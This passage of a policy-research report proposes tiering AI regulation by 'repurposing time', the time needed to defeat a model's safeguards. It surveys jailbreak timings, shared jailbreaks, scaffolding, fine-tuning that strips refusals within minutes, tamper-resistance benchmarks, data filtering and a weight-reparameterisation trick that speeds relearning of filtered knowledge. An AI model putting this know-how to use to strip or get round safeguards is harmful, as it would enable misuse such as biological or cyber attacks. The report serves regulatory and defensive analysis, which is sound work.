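Other proposals are similar in some respects. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give a system the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose. If testers have shown that its safeguards can be removed, the system gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. They note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. *Who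 Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses the most similar quantity. It measures part of the added risk of open release as a delay for each type of actor, but applies this to the decision to publish rather than to regulatory classes.

No law or published proposal sorts AI systems wholly by repurposing time.

### An illustrative scheme with four tiers

The scheme that follows is an illustration of how such a law might work. All its boundaries, times and damages are invented.

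Sorting systems into tiers requires a fixed way to measure repurposing time. The actor is assumed to be a skilled developer with one powerful machine who has done all possible preparation before gaining access to the system. Repurposing time runs from access until the developer has a 10% chance of getting reliable help with a named sensitive use.

| Tier | Repurposing time | Duties |
|---|---|---|
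| Hours | Up to 3 days | Outside tests before release, with and without safeguards; advance notice to defenders if the margin is negative, and the regulator's approval as well |
| Weeks | More than 3 days, up to 8 weeks | Outside tests before release and every month afterwards; advance notice to defenders if the margin is negative |
| Months | More than 8 weeks | Outside tests every three months; report any faster route within 3 days |
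| No known route | Nobody has found a route short of training a new model | Outside tests once a year |

In every tier, the developer must guard any unreleased weights, report serious incidents, and have the system tested again after a material change. To define a material change, a regulator could borrow the list in Tse and colleagues, who recommend new tests after changes to the training data, the training methods, the model's design, its tools or how the developer releases it.

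A system starts in the hours tier, and its developer must provide evidence to move it to a slower one. For the months tier, testers at least as capable as the assumed actor must have spent more than eight weeks trying to turn the system to a dangerous use and failed. A two-day test cannot justify that tier, however good the testers are, unless the regulator is willing to extrapolate. The "no known route" tier should also require a reason to think that the capability is absent, since a failed search may only mean that the testers missed something. An independent body could certify the results, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recommends for its own tiers. Self-assessment by developers would be quicker but would lack an independent check.

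The margin in the table comes from a simple rule:

margin = repurposing time − response time

If the margin is positive, defenders can detect the redirection and act before the system is ready for misuse. If the margin is negative, they will be too late unless they start before the attacker does.

For a hosted system, the response time is how long the host takes to notice the attempt and stop it. For an open-weight system, where only the release gives any warning, it is how long outside defenders need to prepare, counted from the day they learn that the release is coming. Each day of notice before release gives them one more day, so the notice they need is

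notice = response time − repurposing time

whenever that figure is above zero. If defenders need 30 days and attackers need 10, the developer should give at least 20 days' notice.

Both times are estimates, so the regulator should subtract the longest plausible response time from the shortest plausible repurposing time. Suppose testers estimate a hosted system's repurposing time at 10 to 70 days, and the host's response time is between 1 and 12 days. The margin could be as large as 69 days, but the law should treat it as −2 days. The pessimistic figure matters most for open-weight models, because their release is permanent and, as Tse and colleagues warn, estimates of their remaining risk are less certain than those for hosted models.

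### Four invented systems

System A is a hosted general-purpose model with trained refusals, a separate filter, and staff who watch for misuse. System B is an equally capable open-weight model whose only safeguards are trained refusals. Equal capability is a realistic assumption. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

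System C is also an open-weight general-purpose model, but its developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Tse and colleagues regard such filtering as one of the most durable defences now available. System D is a narrow model that designs molecules, and anyone can download it.

For A, B and C, the sensitive use is expert-level help with a biological weapon. For D, it is producing a list of molecules that software predicts to be highly toxic.

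| System | Repurposing time | Response time | Margin | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hosted, layered safeguards | 70 days | 2 days | +68 days | Months |
| B: open-weight, trained refusals only | 4 hours | 60 days | About −60 days | Hours |
| C: open-weight, filtered data | 20 days | 60 days | −40 days | Weeks |
| D: narrow molecule design | 6 hours | 30 days | About −30 days | Hours |

Seventy days is a generous assumption for A. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed a little over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for the better defended of the two systems they compared. A real company would have to show that its system resists a less expert but well-prepared attacker for hundreds of times longer. Until it did, A would be in the hours tier. If the host could detect and stop an attack within an hour or two, A's margin would still be positive, and the developer would need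 outside tests before release but no approval. This gives hosts a reason to invest in fast detection as well as in safeguards that are hard to defeat.

B needs about 60 days' notice and the regulator's approval. If the regulator refused, the developer could host the model or limit downloads to approved users.

C's tier depends on its fastest route, which takes 20 days. Suppose teaching the model the missing biology would take 45 days, which is strictly a time to capability, but an attacker could instead collect the missing information in 20 days and supply it with each request. Filtering adds nearly three weeks compared with B. This is less than the response time, but it reduces the notice required from 60 days to 40.

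D shows that a system has a separate tier for each sensitive use. Redirecting D towards toxic molecules takes six hours. Making it write software for a cyberattack would in effect require training a different model, so for that use it belongs in the "no known route" tier.

Existing rules would sort these systems quite differently. If A, B and C took the same compute to train, the thresholds in California and the EU would treat them alike. Executive Order 14110 would have covered both A and B, because it applied regardless of safeguards. For C, it would have been unclear whether 20 days of work counts as "easily", and whether supplying information to a model modifies it at all. The order would not have covered D, because D is neither trained on broad data nor useful in many contexts, even though someone could redirect it in an afternoon.

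### Severity as a second axis

B and D are both in the hours tier, but they should not carry the same duties, because B could help someone cause an epidemic, while D produces only a list of candidate molecules, which is still far from a weapon. Redirecting an ordinary AI office assistant to sort job applicants takes only a minute. Sorting by repurposing time alone would put that assistant among the most heavily regulated systems in the world, even though the EU already handles this case by attaching duties to the new purpose.

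Invented damage figures make the problem clearer. The expected loss in a year is the chance of a successful misuse multiplied by the damage it would do.

| System | Chance in a year | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | $5 billion | $25 million |
| B | 4% | $5 billion | $200 million |
| C | 2% | $5 billion | $100 million |
| D | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |

D can be redirected 280 times faster than A, but A's expected loss is more than 12 times as large as D's. The damage should include only what the system adds, so a regulator would subtract the risk that exists without it, as Clymer and colleagues do.

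Tiers that rate repurposing time and severity separately let a developer dispute one rating without reopening the other, and testers can measure repurposing time at least roughly. A regulator could instead rank systems by expected loss, but that ranking would depend on the chance of misuse, which is the figure people know least about, and a small change in it can reverse the ranking.

Three levels of severity would be enough for a first version. The top level, catastrophic harm, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, with its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage. Harm that falls short of this definition is serious if it kills anyone or costs more than $10 million, and limited otherwise. For catastrophic harm, the duties of the system's own tier apply. For serious harm, the duties of the next slower tier apply, and for limited harm, only the three basic duties apply.

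B keeps the full duties of the hours tier. D, whose harm is serious, drops to the weeks tier's duties, so its developer must arrange outside tests and give 30 days' notice but doesn't need approval. The office assistant has only the basic duties, and hiring laws cover its remaining risks.

Severity also affects how repurposing time should be measured. The scheme measures the time until the attacker has a 10% chance of success, which may be too lax a standard for a weapon that could kill thousands. If the attacker's chance of success is the same on each day of trying, the time needed to reach a probability of success q is proportional to −ln(1 − q), so reaching 1% takes about a tenth as long as reaching 10%. With a 1% standard, A's repurposing time would fall from 70 days to just under 7, its margin would shrink from 68 days to about 5, and it would move from the months tier to the weeks tier.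 Because the choice of probability alone can change a system's tier, a legislature would have to set the probability for each level of severity before drawing any boundaries in days.

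## Re-prompting and added tools: redirecting a model without changing it

A hosted system like A can move to another tier without any change to its weights. Anyone with an account can give it new instructions or connect it to other software, and for many sensitive uses no safeguard prevents this.

### Lawful redirection and Article 25

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives a fuller version of the CV example. A company licenses a general chatbot and, using only a prepared instruction, has it return a ranked shortlist of job applicants with reasons. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act.

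A provider is normally the business that develops a system and puts it on the market, while a deployer is an organisation that uses it. Deployers have lighter duties, such as telling people that AI is involved in decisions about them and assigning competent staff to oversee it, as Data Protection Report explains. Providers have the full duties of the high-risk tier.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended law, lists three ways someone else can become the provider. They can put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In the recruiting example, a change of purpose is enough, and CERRE stresses that such a change doesn't have to involve any technical change.

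The chatbot's developer then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider. It must share technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that nobody has settled whether such a ban needs technical safeguards. If it does, developers might have to train their models to refuse to rank applicants, and redirecting a chatbot to this use would take longer than typing an instruction.

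None of this applies to recruiting tools until 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 25 is in the third section.

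By then the chatbot's developer may already be the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This would apply especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many developers advertise their products for recruitment.

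The purpose-change rule in Article 25 covers only systems that are not already high-risk. An employer who uses a chatbot to rank applicants might therefore remain a deployer if the developer sells it for all purposes, but would become a provider if the developer sells it only for drafting letters. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts. Their reference to feasible uses comes close to the idea of readiness, but they don't address how long redirection takes.

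It can also be unclear whether everyday use makes a company a provider. CERRE imagines a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. The European Commission draft helps a little, because it treats sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory but treats judging how well a candidate fits the job as high-risk. CERRE, whose members include Microsoft and Booking.com, warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.

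Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, make this harder. An agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job applicants as part of a larger task, although nobody chose to use it for recruitment. Article 25 is written for cases where someone has decided to change the purpose. The original developer may not notice the change either. CERRE finds no direct duty on the new provider to report it, and a developer with many customers may be unable to monitor what they all do.

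Almost any capable chatbot can read a CV, so sorting by repurposing time would put them all in the fastest tier. Repurposing time can help a regulator choose between them only when a safeguard makes the sensitive use harder.

### How long safeguards held against expert testers

The best public figures on misuse are still those the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025. Getting past the safeguards took 10 minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later. The two attacks worked about equally well, so a lower standard of success does not explain the gap. For its comparisons across developers and types of request, the institute counted an attack as successful only if the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

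The British government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The institute did not name the two systems, so some of the gap may reflect differences between developers rather than progress over time. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, also compared the latest models from different developers and found that some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, a tenfold difference.

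The type of request matters even more. Getting past the model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute explains that some filters are built for a single kind of misuse, and that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate customers. A developer can refuse a narrow set of questions about pathogens with little effect on most users, but a model that refused every question about computer security would be much less useful to programmers.

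A regulator cannot estimate these times from a model's capability, because the institute found only a weak correlation, about 0.3, between capability and resistance to attack. The data came from a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, and the competition measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how long they took. According to the institute, a more capable model can be easier to attack if its developer has not improved the defences to match.

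There are fewer figures for 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is not directly comparable with the seven hours from 2025, because the use was different and the article does not define success. In February, AISI had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does more of the search for jailbreaks, expert hours become a worse measure of the effort an attack takes.

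The cost of jailbreaking a model also varies widely. Drawing on FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at about $278 for the second-weakest model, nearly five times the figure for the weakest. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models.

### Why these times make poor tiers

All the times in the institute's tests, from 10 minutes to just over seven hours, would fall in the illustrative scheme's hours tier, which runs up to three days, so the scheme would treat the best and worst defended of these systems alike. A legislature could add a boundary at one hour, but a system's tier would then depend heavily on whether the testers already knew a suitable attack.

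A single model can also have several repurposing times, depending on the use and on how the customer gets access to it. The institute notes that developers sell some kinds of access without all the usual safeguards. If the law used the shortest time for any harmful request, a developer that had spent heavily on biological safeguards would get no credit for them. Rating every combination of use and access separately might give one product a dozen tiers, each needing its own tests.

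Sharing jailbreaks creates a bigger problem. If one expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 200 other people then spend five minutes each applying it, the average is about seven minutes per person. A measured time of seven hours would be far too long for everyone except the expert. The repurposing time for the other 200 people depends on whether someone has published a working attack, which a regulator can't learn by examining the system.

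Testers also learn from the test. A team that has spent seven hours developing an attack could repeat it the next day in minutes, so the same team can never reproduce the seven-hour result on an unchanged system. Davies says that each time defenders made progress, the team developed more sophisticated attacks, so next year's testers may need less time than this year's.

### What a host can do

The best reply to these objections is that a host can block a jailbreak and ban the customers who use it. Davies describes working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks, and AISI says its biosecurity tests with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also attributes some of the progress in safeguards to finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

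For a hosted system, the repurposing time matters less by itself than in combination with the host's response time. Imagine one team that works around the clock and starts looking for a new jailbreak whenever the host closes the old one. If every search takes equally long, the share of the time in which the team has a working jailbreak is

exposed share = response time ÷ (search time + response time)

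| Search time | Host's response time | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 2 days | 87% |
| 7 hours | 1 hour | 13% |
| 70 days | 2 days | 3% |
| 70 days | 1 hour | 0.06% |

A system that takes seven hours to jailbreak is almost always open to this team if the host needs two days to react, but is usually closed if the host needs an hour. This suggests that a regulator should test both how long a jailbreak takes to find and how quickly the host notices and closes it. The host controls its own response and can practise it, whereas the search time depends partly on what attackers discover.

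Some of the calculation's assumptions favor the host. Several teams searching separately would find jailbreaks more often than one. A fix may stop the attack the host has seen but not a close variant. The response time also starts only when there is something for the host to notice. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it sparingly may have it for months, whereas publishing it would help many other people but also alert the host.

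By December 2025, Davies' team had still jailbroken every system it had tried. Patching lengthens the time until the next jailbreak, and can do so more than once, but nothing in the institute's results suggests that patching has made any system impossible to jailbreak.

### Tools and scaffolding

Attackers also want the model to be good at the task once it agrees to help. They can improve its performance without further training by adding scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, break a job into steps and track its progress. To test how much this matters for cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffolding, including its standing instructions and tools, without changing its weights.

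Tuning the scaffolding raised the model's success rate on the institute's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. To succeed on a quarter of the tasks, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens, the small units of text by which developers usually charge. It is unclear from the institute's account whether the staff tuned the scaffolding on the same tasks they used to measure the gain. If they did, the improvement on unfamiliar tasks would probably be smaller.

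Scaffolding has the same effect in ordinary programming, where it raised the best models' average success rate on a public test of software engineering by almost 40% in late 2024. For a time, a new model with only basic scaffolding did worse than the previous generation's best agent, so someone with an older model and good software could be ahead of someone who had waited for a newer model. The institute found that the gap had narrowed in its latest tests in 2025, but it could not tell whether this would last.

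Giving a finished model more computing power has a similar effect. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use in a test changes how capable it appears and how difficult the tasks it can solve are. Neither the extra computing power nor scaffolding counts toward the training-compute thresholds in California or the EU.

A regulator who tests a model with poor scaffolding may conclude that it can't do something dangerous when an attacker with better scaffolding could make it do so within days. The attacker can also build the scaffolding beforehand, using a different model. If the scaffolding takes two weeks to build and the jailbreak takes seven hours, building it beforehand cuts the repurposing time from just over two weeks to seven hours. This is another reason to assume, as the IAEA does, that everything except the last step is ready.

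European law may take some of these changes into account. A change to a system that is already high-risk counts as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. CERRE suggests that official guidance list the kinds of change that might qualify, including new tools, scaffolding, revised instructions and reconfigured filters. It also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a large one. But a general chatbot that nobody has classified as high-risk has no original assessment to compare the changes with.

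### How system A changes tier

System A began in the months tier, with a repurposing time of 70 days. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes 20 minutes to apply, A's history might look like this:

| Day | Event | Repurposing time | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The host releases A | 70 days | Months |
| 40 | Someone publishes a jailbreak | 20 minutes | Hours |
| 42 | The host blocks it | Unknown until testers try again | Hours |
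| 46 | Testers have failed for more than three days | More than 3 days | Weeks |
| 99 | Testers have failed for more than eight weeks | More than 8 weeks | Months |

A immediately falls two tiers and needs almost two months to return, because its earlier tests missed the published route and so are weak evidence that no other exists. While the jailbreak works, A's margin is about −2 days. In the hours tier, such a margin would require advance notice and the regulator's approval, which make little sense for a system that people are already using.

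A more practical law would let A keep its tier if the host closed the route within three days, which is already the scheme's deadline for reporting one. Whether that is safe depends on how much help an attacker needs. If an attacker needs 100 answers and can use ten a day, they would get only 20 before the host blocked the jailbreak on day 42. But an attacker who needs one good answer would have it within the hour, and would still have it after the host blocked the jailbreak.

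A's tier for other uses can change separately. It might be in the hours tier for help with cyberattacks while in the months tier for biological misuse. If the host adds a web browser or lets A run programs, that is a material change, and the host must have A retested. But a customer can build equivalent tools and connect them to A without the host changing anything, and the host may find out about them only from the requests it receives.

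## Fine-tuning: how long safeguards in the weights last

The host of system A can block a jailbreak when it finds one, but the developers of systems B and C gave up that option when they published the weights. Anyone who downloads B or C can train it further, so how quickly these systems can be repurposed depends on how hard it is to undo the safeguards in the weights.

### Removing refusals and teaching new knowledge

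An attacker may use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that suppress a capability, or to teach the model a capability that it lacks.

Removing a model's refusals is usually quick because safety training changes the model very little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper" on top of capabilities that stay in place. Removing the wrapper doesn't require teaching the model anything new.

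Teaching a model something new can take much longer, because the attacker has to find or write suitable material and train the model on enough of it. The time also depends on the model's earlier training. A model already trained on a lot of ordinary biology needs less further training in dangerous biology than one trained on none.

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the article. The journalists used existing free software. Its creator told the Financial Times that the safeguards on Google's Gemma 4 were removed less than 90 minutes after the model's release.

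The ten minutes cover only the removal, while the 90 minutes began when Google published the model. The 90-minute figure is also the creator's own claim, and neither figure includes the time spent writing the software. The article gives no measure of how accurate the altered model's answers were. Still, ten minutes is a convincing upper bound for removing the refusals from that model, even for someone with little skill. Repurposing time depends on the fastest method, so it doesn't matter whether the software fine-tunes the model or alters it in some other way. Google replied that this is a known technical challenge for all open models.

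### Defences that outsiders have tested

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defences built in, against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how willing, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that answers every request but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to a criminal.

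Every model failed, with the worst attack on each scoring above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer. Under one type of attack, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, while a related 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.83. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test, before any attack, from about 45% to 18%.

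Part of the study suggests that a defence can look good to its inventors because they tuned it against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences to resist an attack limited to 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. One defence cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither defence got any model's score below 0.82.

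*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that papers on new defences often claim a model withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps. The two figures are in different units.

The difference between steps and examples matters because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples a step, the number O'Brien and colleagues used, 5,000 examples make about 310 steps. A claim of "thousands" of examples and a finding of "several hundred" steps could therefore describe the same resistance. A claim of 50,000 examples would still be about 3,100 steps, so the difference in units may explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

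### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to. In TamperBench, an undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that a defence meant to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

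A hospital group that fine-tunes a model on X-rays could therefore end up with one that reads X-rays better but refuses fewer harmful requests. There is no attacker to detect, and the hospital will probably not notice the change unless it retests the model's refusals. The EU's rule for modifiers would not apply, because such training uses far less than the rule's threshold of a third of the original compute.

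For an open-weight model, accidental loss of refusals hardly affects the tier, since anyone can remove them deliberately within minutes. It matters more for a hosted model if the host sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer's version could drop from the months tier to the hours tier while the standard version stays in the months tier. The host can test each customer's version before switching it on, so a readiness-based law could reasonably require it to do so.

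### Leaving the knowledge out

Since refusals are so easy to remove, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model instead. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first searched every document for terms common in writing about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of those in the main stage of training and 9.4% of those in a short final stage. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and put some of them back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

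To avoid handling real weapons information, the team measured the results with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore used a subset that other models could not guess, and a second format in which the model never sees the answer choices side by side. In the second format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities were unharmed.

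The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text. That was more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, were not trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of the same size. They also acknowledge that the questions test recall rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. They consider 10,000 steps "not a very large amount", because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at very little extra cost.

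The filtered models also did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. An added safeguard prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can look up the passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where knowing what to look for is part of the expertise. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, models with and without the relevant knowledge have not been compared on complex, real tasks when both have search tools.

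Filtering training data seems to work better for limiting what a model knows than for shaping how it behaves. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model never trained on dangerous material may not recognise a malicious request.

### The same model in different coordinates

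In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues questioned whether missing knowledge had slowed the attacks. They took two Deep Ignorance models, the strictly filtered one and the unfiltered one, and rewrote their weights in different coordinates. Many different sets of weights give the same answers to every question, but models with some of them learn faster than models with others.

A model with a single weight w shows why. Suppose its loss is (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Fine-tuning starts at w = 0, and each update subtracts the slope of the loss times a learning rate of 0.1. This closes 10% of the remaining gap, so getting within 1% of the target takes 44 updates. Writing the weight as w = 3u doesn't change the model's answers, but if fine-tuning adjusts u instead of w, each update closes 0.1 × 3² = 90% of the remaining gap, and two updates are enough.

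If a model had only one weight, an attacker could get the same effect as a change of coordinates by raising the learning rate. But in a model with billions of weights, a change of coordinates can speed up learning in some parts and slow it in others, which a single learning rate cannot do.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each version of the two models for 293 updates on about 1,170 of the biology questions and kept back 100 questions for a final test. They repeated every run with three random orderings of the questions (seeds). The rewriting took little compute and needed no extra data or training.

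| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original form | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, rewriting the filtered model erased the advantage of filtering. Rewriting the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the dangerous material, made it slower to recover than a model trained on none of it. But an attacker would rewrite a slow model back into a faster form, so only the faster version of each model matters for repurposing time. Both faster versions took 125 updates. On new questions, the filtered model was still six percentage points behind the unfiltered one.

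The paper calls the earlier resistance an artifact of how the weights were written, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The experiment covered one family of 6.9-billion-parameter models and trained them on test questions for 293 updates, while the original attacks used biology text and ran for up to 10,000 updates. Scores on the 100 new questions have a sampling error of about five points. The set also included questions that are easy to guess, so some of the improvement may be skill at multiple choice. The filtered model scored 45.3%, about what it would have scored by always picking the longest answer.

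Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and accept that filtering may still slow an attack. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The experiment still gives good reason to distrust any comparison of recovery speeds based on only one form of each model.

In a second experiment, on unlearning, the researchers trained a very small language model to sort news stories and then removed part of that ability. In one run the model recovered in 280 updates, but a rewritten copy that gave identical answers needed only 25. Copies never trained to sort the stories learned the task in about 75 updates, while copies that had learned it and lost it took about 250 on average. Fast learning is therefore poor evidence that a model had retained a hidden ability.

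### What it costs to undo filtering

A protein language model learns patterns in the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of such models. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viruses, while their performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79.

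The computing needed to restore a model grew faster than the model's size. The largest model tested, with 3 billion parameters, is 20 times the size of the 150-million-parameter model but took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing to restore. A much larger model might therefore need far more, though the study tested none above 3 billion. The researchers found data easily because the missing sequences come from a public database.

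Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the Deep Ignorance attacks would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed for their tests had cost more than $200,000 to create. They think good data for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of experts' time, though it is unclear how good the data would have to be.

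A developer can also train a model against the material that was filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of those documents at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model perform as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

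| Model size | Filtering alone | Unlearning after pretraining | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, and at the largest size it made the attacker's job 20 times as long. The attack still needed only two million tokens, which is about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data and less than 1% of what the Deep Ignorance attacks used. At the speed of those attacks it would take a few minutes, so the model would stay in the fastest tier despite the stronger defence.

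### Testing a model before its release

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

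Training again removed the refusals easily, cutting the refusal rate to nearly zero while leaving general ability about the same. Further training on biology, together with web browsing, raised the model's scores on several tests. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on average in tests by SecureBio, an outside group. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model failed every exercise on a simulated network unless it got hints.

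OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisory group reached the same conclusion about the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. The group also had evidence that most of the model's biology scores were close to those of open models already available for download.

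The case for release therefore rested on the model's limited capability, not on the durability of its safeguards. This kind of test measures how far a well-funded attacker could get, but Wallace and colleagues do not say how long each improvement took. A regulator would need those times to place gpt-oss in a tier. The company was also judging its own product, and its researchers list ways they may have underestimated the danger, including small training datasets and simple tools.

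OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data. When the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable model without this reduction, they saw no clear effect on biology scores. This filtering was much milder than that of O'Brien and colleagues, so readers can learn little from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model could do afterwards.

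Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example, and Casper and colleagues still knew of none in August 2026. Tse and colleagues wrote in November that developers should treat worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning as necessary before open release. In their account of GLM-5.3's staged release, they do not say whether the security partners who evaluated the model also fine-tuned it.

### Steps, money or hours

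Researchers usually report resistance in training steps. This is sensible when they compare two defences under the same attack, but a step has no fixed size. It can process four examples or 400, and the coordinates of the weights can change how much it achieves. For a regulator, the time to teach a model something new is closer to

T = data time + setup time + (number of steps × time per step)

One Deep Ignorance attack would take about five hours on two chips, or a little under two seconds a step. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to gather data and two days to set up the training. At that speed, a defence that lasts 300 steps adds nine minutes to those 22 days, and one that lasts 10,000 steps adds five hours. The second defence is more than 30 times stronger by the usual measure, yet it makes the whole project only about 1% longer. If someone else has already published the data, the project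 takes a little over two days with either defence.

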